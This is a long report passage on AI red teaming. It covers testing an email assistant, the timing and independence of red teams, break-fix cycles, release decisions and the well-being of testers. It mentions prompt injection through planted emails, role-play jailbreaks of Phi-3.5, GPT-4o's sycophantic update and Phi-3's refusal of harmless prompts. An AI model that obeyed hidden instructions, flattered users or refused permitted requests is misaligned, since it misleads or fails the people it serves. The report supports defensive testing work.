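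| Judging | Two pharmacists working separately, with their guide attached; they disagreed on one answer |
| Severity | The patient takes 15 mg instead of 10 mg, which could be dangerous with some drugs |
| Comparison | The clinic's own email gives the right dose |
| Not tested | Questions in Spanish, other drugs, the phone app |
| Disclosure | Nobody outside the company knows |

In many places it is illegal to possess sexual images of children, including generated ones, so a tester who attaches such an image to a report as proof may commit a crime. Only one of the 12 forms gave any guidance on this. A team that tests image generators should get legal advice before it starts and agree on how to report such a result without keeping the image.

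The team should also write up the tests that found nothing and report their numbers just as carefully. Developers rarely do this. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. For the email assistant, two sentences would be enough: "Pharmacists found no wrong doses in 300 summaries of short English messages from invented clinics, so the rate for messages like these is probably below 1%. We did not test longer messages, other languages or deliberate attacks."

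## Timing, independence and getting problems fixed

Suppose the blue team receives the report on the two tablets eight days before the email assistant's launch. The repair will take two weeks, and the product director has already paid for advertising. (These figures are invented.) A clear report helps, but finishing the repair in time also depends on when testing started, whom the testers answer to and who can postpone the launch.

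### Seventeen interviews in China

For *Organization Matters*, Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Eight were in-house red-teamers or engineers who doubled as red-teamers, five were university researchers and two worked for outsourcing firms. The others were a product manager and an outside expert on crisis management. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

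The researchers recruited people through sites such as LinkedIn and WeChat and asked them to suggest others, so some of the 17 interviewees may have described the same workplaces. Beginners also seldom hear why a manager overruled them. The study therefore can't show how common any problem is, but the interviewees described events that companies rarely disclose, including an order to stop testing.

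Ren, Cheon and Li sort the problems into three patterns. In "organizational resistance", a company refuses to act on serious findings, often because they arrive late. In "organizational mediocracy", it does just enough to avoid punishment. In "organizational inertia", testers find little because their working conditions discourage them from looking hard.

### Findings that come too late

Eleven interviewees described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem means redoing finished work. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that they should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later.

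Another tester worked on weather prediction software. His team got in through a backdoor and paused the sensors linked to the AI. They also produced fake reports of weather disasters. The leaders at first thought these might make good social media promotion, but later they were furious and ordered the testers to stop the attacks. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not fix it.

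The testers were also often outnumbered and junior. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who thinks a senior engineer's design is unsafe will probably need someone senior to argue on their behalf.

These accounts come from one side, and the managers may have thought some of the attacks unrealistic. But a manager with a launch date has an obvious reason to resist, and the problem also occurs outside China. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of a red-teaming tool, reports that industry red teaming competes for time and attention within product release cycles.

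Ren, Cheon and Li recommend testing throughout development, when changes cost less and developers have less finished work to defend.

### Testing from the first idea to retirement

Majumdar and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into seven stages and want a red team to question assumptions at each. The table applies their stages to the email assistant.

| Stage | A question for the red team to raise |
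|---|---|
| Inception | Does this need AI, or would showing the first two lines of each email be enough? |
| Design | Should the assistant be able to mark messages as read without asking? |
| Data | Do the example emails include any from clinics, or any in Spanish? |
| Development | Could somebody tamper with the outside software that the assistant uses? |
| Deployment | If an update fails, do customers still have an ordinary inbox? |
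| Maintenance | Would anyone notice if the summaries slowly got worse? |
| Retirement | Who deletes the stored emails, and who keeps the record of past failures? |

The design question is easiest to settle early. Before anyone has written code, the company needs only an hour's discussion to drop the permission to mark messages as read. Once customers rely on the feature, removing it takes engineering work and brings complaints.

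Majumdar and colleagues also want the exercise to be blameless. They describe red teaming as a joint attempt to work out what the organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in the real world, rather than a contest to collect clever "gotcha" flags. Developers who expect punishment will defend bad assumptions when they might otherwise have pointed out more of them. A blameless exercise might have helped in the weather case, where managers seem to have taken the findings as a personal attack. Somebody still has to be answerable for fixing the problems, though.

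Their proposal is based on argument rather than a trial, and they acknowledge several drawbacks. Departments have to work together, and the organisation needs standard ways to disclose and respond to flaws. Much of the software for tracing problems across a whole system doesn't exist yet. The proposal also depends on cybersecurity methods working on AI, and they may not work on systems that behave differently from run to run.

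They give no prices, but we can roughly estimate the time needed for the email assistant. If an engineer, a pharmacist and a product manager meet for an hour at each of the seven stages, that takes 21 hours in total, or more than two and a half working days. That is a significant amount of time for a company that had only ten days for testing, though it is probably worthwhile.

Early questions can't replace late tests, because some failures depend on how the finished product behaves. Nobody in a design meeting would have guessed that the assistant keeps an old dose when a correction arrives separately. The company needs both, and if it can do only a little early work, it should do it during the inception and design stages, when changes are cheapest.

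Developers of the most advanced models have another reason to start early, because their own staff use a model long before the public does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. Apollo stood to gain from this argument because it was working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, an outsider with an employee's access. The argument is still a good one, since a test just before release can't prevent harm a model has already done inside the company.

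### Testing only what the regulator asks for

*Organization Matters* describes some testers who worked from lists of banned words. At a social media company, four testers checked a bot that wrote comments under users' posts. Each had a share of the list, and their discussions didn't go beyond it. The crisis management expert tested a government chatbot against four to five thousand terms that government agencies and internet monitoring firms had compiled. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them.

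Checking answers against a list of banned terms gives a result that is easy to read, but an answer can avoid every term and still tell a patient to take both tablets. A team that uses a list also doesn't have to decide whom it is protecting. When Ren, Cheon and Li asked whom teams were protecting, they got vague answers, such as teenagers or "only consumers" of a shopping platform.

An engineer at an e-commerce company said that violations were common and that regulators were unlikely to single the company out unless it was the worst. Being the safest, she said, would make the customer experience worse, so the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant. If regulators punish only the worst offender, every other company has a reason to think this way.

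One team testing a therapy chatbot did more than the minimum. It watched for signs of distress in the people who tried the chatbot and arranged for a counsellor to follow up with anyone who seemed distressed, because it considered this a duty to people helping with the test.

Word lists are also an obvious job for software, which would free people for less predictable tests. Yet of the 15 people in the study's main round of interviews, 11 had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but didn't rely on them, calling them inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One of the few who used AI had ChatGPT rewrite false stories in many versions, and his outnumbered team began to lead the exercises. The study came out in November 2025 and the tools have improved a great deal since, so these complaints may be out of date.

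Some evidence suggests that companies that test continuously also fix flaws faster. *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, by the security testing company Cobalt, draws on tests at more than 2,700 organisations. Those with a continuous programme were 4.5 times as likely to fix critical flaws within three days as those that tested ad hoc or for compliance. Cobalt sells continuous testing, and organisations that buy it may already have been better run, so the figure doesn't show that continuous testing caused the faster fixes.

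### Independence and closeness

Ren, Cheon and Li also argue that testers who work closely with developers become less inventive. A university researcher told them that red-teamers who know how a model was trained look for flaws along the same lines and fall into the developers' "defense trap". A manager told the crisis management expert not to use attacks documented online, because engineers would already have fixed them. That was a poor assumption, since an old attack may still work and takes only minutes to try.

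The evidence here is thinner than for late testing. The main statement comes from one researcher, and nobody compared what close and distant testers found. The idea is plausible, because people who share an office come to share assumptions. But insiders know where the old code is and which features were rushed. They can also talk directly to the engineer responsible, who is more likely to act on a colleague's request than on a stranger's report.

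Outsiders aren't necessarily independent either. Both testers who spoke of managers wanting the blue team to win worked for outsourcing firms. A contractor who hopes for another contract has a reason to please the client, while an employee who reports to the head of security may be able to ignore the product director. To judge a tester's independence, it helps to ask who can end the job, who chooses the targets and who may edit the report.

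At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Red teamers who don't have to fix a flaw themselves have no reason to overlook it because the work would take a month. But they may propose impractical fixes, or hand over a problem and forget about it.

In several of the organisations that Ren, Cheon and Li studied, the same people tested systems and recommended fixes. One tester ran attacks, analysed the results and suggested improvements to the relevant departments. Another worked in a team that attacked an app and then identified where and how to fix it. This arrangement is quick, and a small company may have no alternative, but the testers can end up approving their own work.

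Microsoft's team also sees promise in purple teaming, in which attack and defence continue side by side. It suggests that this may make attacks more expensive than a single round of testing would, but gives no figures. Attackers and defenders can share what they know, provided that whoever wrote a repair doesn't decide whether it passes. On that condition, the email assistant's company could let its two engineers attack and repair together. For the dose failures, a pharmacist could decide whether a repair passes.

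### A break-fix cycle, step by step

The old-dose failure, which appeared in 31 of 100 runs when the clinic's correction came separately, shows how a break-fix cycle works.

The cycle begins with a report, which may include flaws that can't be fully fixed. An engineer may be able to repair the old-dose failure completely, but nobody can yet make a model fully resistant to prompt injection. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording each unpatchable flaw as a class, with a separate entry for each attack that works. The email assistant's team would close the entry for the fake marketing email once a repair stopped that attack, but keep the class "follows instructions hidden in emails" open. Otherwise, a manager might see one closed entry and think the whole problem was fixed.

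Next, the report needs one named owner with a deadline. If it is assigned to "the AI team", everyone on the team can assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. For the old dose, the owner might be the engineer responsible for how the assistant groups related messages.

She makes a repair. The assistant will now look for the most recent dose of a drug anywhere in the mailbox and use that.

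Then a tester reruns the original messages, and the assistant gets the dose wrong in only two of 100 runs. The repair is less reliable in similar cases. The tester also writes new messages, in which the correction comes from a pharmacy or the clinic corrects its own correction, and the assistant fails in 12 of 50.

Research on ordinary software gives a reason to expect this. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes contests in which AI agents attacked and repaired programs in turn. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the repair and got in anyway. These figures probably overstate how often repairs fail in practice, because many attackers can't read the repair. The rounds also belonged to continuing contests, so they aren't 117 independent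 trials. Even so, rerunning the original attack is too weak a test of whether a repair will stop an attacker who adapts.

Once the repair passes, the company keeps the old and new messages as a *regression test*, a fixed set it runs after every change to check that old failures haven't returned.

The last step is to look for new harms caused by the repair. Suppose the woman who manages her father's prescriptions takes the same drug as he does. The repaired assistant finds the most recent dose, which is his, and puts it in the summary of her message. The assistant got this right before the repair, and rerunning the old-dose tests would not reveal the change.

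Code repairs cause new problems fairly often. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that when four AI models repaired flaws in programs, between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced at least one new finding. The rate may differ for repairs to a model's behaviour, but a team has little reason to assume it is zero.

Microsoft's team wants repeated rounds of this cycle to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain, though it doesn't expect them to produce a perfectly safe system. That standard makes sense for the hidden deadline, where somebody has to put in effort, but not for the dose, because a patient who gets a wrong summary wasn't trying to cause one. For failures in ordinary use, the company has to set a failure rate it considers acceptable and test against it.

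### What Microsoft measured with Phi-3

Microsoft used break-fix cycles on Phi-3, a family of small language models first released in April 2024. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a five-stage cycle that the company repeated several times. Staff assembled examples of safe behaviour, trained the models on them, and used benchmarks to choose promising versions. The red team then attacked those versions, and staff used the weaknesses found by the red team and the benchmarks to decide what went into the next set of examples.

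The red team worked independently of the people who trained the models. It took its harm categories from Microsoft's company-wide standard, so the categories didn't necessarily match those in the training examples. Its members imitated users who simply asked for harmful content and users who tried common encodings and well-known jailbreaks. They tested both approaches in single messages and in longer conversations, automating much of the work and checking the automated scores by hand.

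After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to a set of the red team's prompts. This is one of the few published measurements of a whole break-fix process, but the models may partly have learned to handle that team's style of attack, because the training examples drew on its reports. Microsoft doesn't say in the paper whether it kept the test prompts out of training. The measurement also compares only the start and end of the process, so it can't show how much each round contributed. Microsoft reports that repeated rounds reduced many more risks than a single round of training typically can, but gives no figures for this.

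The Phi-3 models also refused many harmless requests. On a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, Phi-3-medium refused 79% of the harmful prompts and 12.4% of the harmless ones, while Meta's Llama 3 refused 81.5% and 2.4%. Microsoft describes Llama 3 as slightly better, but that understates the difference on harmless prompts, which Phi-3-medium refused about five times as often. Phi-3-small refused more than a quarter of them. Without figures from before the cycles, nobody can tell how many of these refusals the repairs caused, so a team that runs such a cycle should also measure refusals at the start.

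The red team still found problems when it later tested Phi-3.5 in four languages. Role-play over several messages got the model to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages.

### How often findings lead to repairs

Cobalt's clients fix serious flaws less often in AI products than in other software. They had fixed 38% of the high-risk findings in applications built on language models, the lowest share for any type of application. A year earlier the figure was 21%, compared with 69% for serious findings of all kinds, according to SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025).

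Cobalt's chief technology officer attributes the low rate largely to flaws inside the models, which the companies using them often can't repair. The gap may also be partly because many of the AI findings are recent, so their owners have had less time to fix them. A company can often reduce the harm without changing the model. For example, the email assistant's maker can't retrain its supplier's model, but it can show the clinic's own sentence about the dose beside the summary.

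Managers may not know how slow repairs are. In Cobalt's survey of 450 security professionals, 57% of top executives believed their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of the practitioners who did the work agreed.

Developers of programs that connect AI models to outside tools have a better but uneven record of fixing reported flaws. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) tracked 53 of these flaws. Developers gave 33 a high-priority repair and eight a low-priority one. They replied about another nine but didn't repair them, and never replied about the other three. Repairs took 37 days on average.

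How a report reaches the owner also seems to matter. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find software flaws, reports that outside maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws reported to them in bulk. Google's Chrome browser fixed reports that named an AI system as the finder in a median of 16 to 26 days, faster than other outside reports. So maintainers don't necessarily ignore a flaw because software found it. A blue team that gets 500 unsorted results from an overnight attack is in much the same position as the outside maintainers, and will probably fix more if the red team sends five distinct problems instead.

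### Who can delay a release

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt an update to GPT-4o behaved slightly oddly. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version, so the company released it. The model turned out to flatter people, fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls the launch the wrong decision. The company's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none tested for flattery. OpenAI launched because the numbers were good, despite the testers' unease. Afterwards it committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is people's judgement. These testers weren't a red team, but a red team's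 findings can be overridden in the same way if nobody has decided beforehand whether they can stop a release.

When Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises in 2024, none had led a company to withhold a model, but that has since changed. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The company had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. In November, Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, and also limited its employees' use of the model. Anthropic's chief executive said the delay could be extended, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

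Both companies made these decisions themselves and could have decided otherwise. OpenAI has a safety committee that can delay or block releases, but its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever done so, UNB reports. Reviewers for an AI safety index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index itself, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), adds that companies' safety frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide.

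Governments can also intervene. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5. But Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) points out that the country had not settled who should make such a decision, or on what evidence.

Outside evaluators have gained access to AI companies, but access doesn't itself give them authority over launches. Anthropic has begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) specifies that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. A public report can embarrass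 a company into delaying a launch, but it can't stop one by itself. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't influence decisions.

The email assistant's company has no safety committee, but before testing began it could have agreed in writing that any failure likely to put a patient in hospital blocks the launch. It could also have given that decision to somebody other than the product director. The launch is eight days away and the repair takes two weeks, but that person has an option between launching a dangerous product and cancelling everything. The assistant could launch on time but show messages from clinics in full instead of summarizing them, and refuse questions about medicine until the repair has passed testing.

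## Protecting red-teamers from the harm of the work

Testing for a garbled dose is unlikely to distress anyone, but testing whether the email assistant will help a user threaten a former partner could. The tester has to write as a stalker, read the reply and, if it is too mild, ask for something more frightening. People who test image generators or general chatbots may spend hours every week doing the same with torture, racist propaganda or the sexual abuse of children.

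### How the work can hurt people

Repeatedly seeing distressing material can alone do harm. In a survey of 188 content moderators, who review what users post online, those who saw such material more often were more distressed. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites this survey in arguing that employers should treat red-teamers' mental health as a workplace safety issue.

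Red-teamers also have to produce the material. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes a tester who plays a harasser or trafficker, invents a plan that person might use, and then judges how harmful the answer is. It quotes a motto suggested by a red-teamer: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Someone who is good at this may start to wonder what kind of person they are. Psychologists use the term *moral injury* for the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something they believe is deeply wrong.

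Mistreating a chatbot may distress a red-teamer even if the chatbot, as far as the tester knows, has no feelings to hurt. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. The participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, and they showed some even when they could communicate with her only by text. The paper also compares red-teamers to soldiers who have killed, but that comparison is much weaker because those deaths were real.

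Testers may also feel responsible for the failures they miss. No search finds every failure, and a missed one may hurt somebody after release. In a survey reported in *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), two people who worked with harmful content said they kept going over past decisions outside working hours. The survey doesn't measure how common this is among red-teamers.

### How it differs from content moderation

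Much of the argument about red-teamers relies on research into content moderators, and the two jobs overlap. Of the nine red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey, four also moderated content and labelled data. Both groups often work under confidentiality agreements, which make it harder to talk about a bad day.

Red-teamers help to make the harmful material they read, unlike content moderators, who judge what other people made. Moderators may also see real victims, and occasionally learn that their report helped to rescue a child. A red-teamer who gets a model to describe child abuse has nobody to rescue, and may never hear whether the developer fixed the problem.

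The red-teamers in the survey also spent fewer hours on such content, a median of 15 hours a week and 1.5 hours at a stretch, while most of the whole sample spent 30 to 40 hours a week. Findings about moderators may therefore overstate what exposure does to a typical red-teamer, and we can learn little from them about the guilt of having written the prompts. The survey dates from the summer of 2023, when few people red-teamed AI full time, so the hours may have risen since.

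### What studies of red-teamers have found

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated, labelled or red-teamed content, and interviewed 22, seven of whom did red teaming. Some described intrusive thoughts, guilt and constant alertness to danger. One described the work as "scarring" their brain for money. On average, though, people rated their sleep between fair and good, and rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts.

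Workers who spent more hours at a stretch with the material tended to sleep worse, but those hours accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in sleep (r = 0.43). When the researchers later showed their findings to 14 content workers, moral injury was among the problems the workers were least inclined to recognise. Only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so their responses don't establish how red-teamers feel.

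The best before-and-after measurements come from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, in which 20 people tried to make chatbots insult people like themselves. The participants had attended South Korean universities outside Seoul, whose graduates many Koreans look down on. After one session, their distress had risen (d = 1.08, conventionally a large effect). They also thought less of their group's standing, though their own self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well.

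Getting a chatbot to break the rules could be painful. One participant said that the chatbot's insults felt like "the whole world" speaking, because it had learned from so many people. Another, who never got a chatbot to break the rules, was still ashamed of having repeatedly presented himself as inferior to provoke it. Yet most participants were willing to do the work again, many felt proud of protecting people like themselves, and 14 wanted more time.

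Without a comparison group, the study can't separate the effect of red teaming from that of simply reading insults for 45 minutes. It also didn't follow participants long enough to show whether the distress lasted. It is good evidence that one short session can upset people, but it can't show the effects of doing this work for years.

The literature is also less independent than it looks. Both Pendse and colleagues and Gillespie and colleagues rely on the findings in *AURA*, and Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote all three works.

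### Who gets the worst material

In *Organization Matters*, the interview study of red-teamers in China, most companies offered no formal psychological support. One tester said his company gave some guidance in meetings but left staff responsible for their own mental health. Another felt he was harming his colleagues by passing disturbing material on to them.

A woman at an e-commerce company described how testing for AI-generated pornography had become women's work. Most of the testers were men when she joined. A male colleague said the images had affected his sex life, and a manager accepted that the work could damage men's health. Men who were uncomfortable moved to other work or left, and managers responded to the hazard by replacing them with women, whom they considered more "stable" and less likely to quit.

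That account comes mainly from one person, and only two of the study's interviewees were women, so we can't tell from it how common the practice is. But it could happen elsewhere without anyone planning it. If people are allowed to refuse a task and the manager then asks the next person, the task will end up with whoever finds it hardest to say no. Often this will be an intern or a contractor, who may also get less support. A red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that their employer's well-being sessions were "not for vendors".

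Choosing testers for their experience of a stereotype creates a similar problem. They are more likely to recognise the harm, but they also have to read insults about themselves. One red-teamer in *AURA* wanted a diverse team for this kind of testing but worried about the long-term effect on the people being stereotyped. A manager should ask these testers whether they want the task, rather than assume that a Black tester will take all the racist material. A monthly tally of hours by person and type of content would show whether the worst work keeps going to the same people.

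### Consent and the right to stop

Informed consent requires telling people what they will see and do before they agree. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 people who designed tasks for crowdworkers, nine of whom had assigned adversarial prompting tasks. The interviewees had no common standard for warnings. Some named hate speech and explained why it might upset people, while others mentioned only "sensitive or controversial material". One assumed workers already knew what the internet was like. Another was shocked when a worker reported getting post-traumatic stress disorder from the content.

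In a second study, *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three representatives of crowdwork platforms. Workers wanted specific warnings, but designers feared these would put people off. Yet a warning works as intended if it puts off someone who has been stalked. For the threatening letters, it might read: "You will write as a man threatening his former wife, for up to an hour. The replies may describe violence."

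Neither study tested whether warnings reduce harm, and research on social media suggests that some warnings make people more anxious beforehand, especially those with past trauma. The main argument for consent is that people are entitled to decide, even if the warning makes nobody feel better. The Korean researchers went further by screening applicants for signs of trauma and excluding seven. This was a sensible precaution, but they didn't test whether it prevented harm.

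**The right to stop** is also a recommendation that no trial has tested. Its value depends on what people lose by stopping. One designer in *Locating Risk* told workers that leaving early wouldn't count against them, but they would lose their pay. The Korean study paid everyone in full, and one participant stopped ten minutes early. *Going PLACES* (2026), which describes a red-teaming exercise with students, told both the students and their supervisors that anyone could drop out without consequences. Telling the supervisors matters because a student might otherwise worry about a professor's reaction. Employees need similar protection so that stopping doesn't count against them in a performance review.

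### Rotation and limits on exposure

Pendse and colleagues recommend rotating red-teamers through varied projects. They take the idea from advice to social workers, whose managers try to give each person a mix of cases. They cite no research that tested it on red-teamers. Rotation gives each tester a break, but it also exposes more people to harmful material, including some who may be more vulnerable than the person they replace. It therefore works better among volunteers than when everyone must take a turn with the worst material.

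The case for limiting hours is somewhat stronger, because both the survey of moderators and *AURA* link more exposure to worse outcomes. These are correlations, and people who sleep badly might work more slowly and so spend longer on each task. Neither source identifies a safe number of hours. The Korean participants became distressed within 45 minutes, so keeping sessions short isn't enough protection.

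A limit on sessions also has to hold when a deadline is near. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that their team allowed only a certain number of sessions a week but was "always overbooked". When the sessions run out, the company could run fewer tests or hire more people, but if it adds sessions every time, the limit has no effect.

### Blurred images and prepared prompts

Changing how images appear has better evidence behind it than most measures, although that evidence comes from content moderation. The Korean researchers cite work in which showing images in greyscale reduced the burden on moderators without impairing their judgement, whereas heavy blurring could make risks hard to assess. A red team could show small, greyscale images by default and let testers reveal colour or detail when needed. Testers should control these settings, because one person interviewed for *AURA* relied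 on black-and-white images and another needed the unfiltered picture to understand the context.

Text is harder to soften, since someone who has to judge a threatening letter must read it. Prepared prompts may at least ease the guilt of writing harmful ones. A red-teamer in the same study found it reassuring to think, "I didn't come up with this." That is one person's experience, and prepared prompts help only with routine checks, since somebody still has to write the new attacks.

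### Debriefing and professional care

Actors who play violent or traumatised characters use *de-roling*, a routine for leaving the character behind, and then talk with others about how the part felt. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers adapt this by using a separate computer profile for attacks, thinking of the attacker as another person, and discussing their feelings as well as their techniques. These steps take little effort and seem harmless, but the researchers report no trial with red-teamers.

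The Korean study included a breathing exercise and a debriefing, led by researchers who explained that discomfort was normal. But participants filled in the second questionnaire before either one, so the results can't show whether they helped. The researchers also suggest counting a chatbot's safe answers as achievements. This is untested too, but it might have helped the participant who felt ashamed after every attack failed.

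The evidence on professional care is mixed. Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to services such as therapy, and those who used them generally found them useful, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used them. In a study of moderators that Pendse and colleagues cite, people were less distressed if they talked to colleagues or had services available, but using the services made no significant difference. Therapy may still have helped, since the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek it.

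Low use of counselling doesn't prove that testers are well. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who concluded that a red-teaming event was safe because nobody had visited the therapists on call. Content moderators have avoided counsellors because they feared that their employer would find out, or that their descriptions would traumatise the counsellor. A company can address the first fear by hiring an outside provider that reports nothing about individuals, and the second by choosing counsellors who already work with moderators or police. Its confidentiality agreement should also state that testers may talk to counsellors and each other about how the work affects them.

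### Why automation doesn't end the exposure

Software can now write and send most attacks, so fewer people need to spend their days imagining abuse. *SURE* (2026), a paper on building a safety dataset, reports using a language model to generate part of the data so that crowdworkers would see less harmful content. But automation doesn't remove the need for people, as Feffer and colleagues point out, and someone still has to review what the software finds.

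Automation can make a reviewer's day worse. In an invented example, a tester used to read 1,000 answers a week, 50 of them vile. The team now runs 20,000 attacks, and a judge model passes on only the 500 answers it classifies as harmful, 400 of them correctly. The tester reads half as many answers but eight times as many vile ones, with fewer dull ones in between. Pendse and colleagues add that people may be left with the strangest and most disturbing material, because automated tools handle it least well. Gillespie and colleagues warn that managers who believe software has taken over the unpleasant work may also cut the support that the remaining reviewers need.

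People may also have to look at such material to train a tool to recognise it. A researcher interviewed for *Organization Matters* compared this to the chicken and the egg, because people had to label harmful content before automated tools could label it for them.

The team can avoid much of this by having people read only a random sample of the flagged answers. With a sample of 30, the tester would see about 24 vile answers a week, roughly half as many as before the team automated anything.
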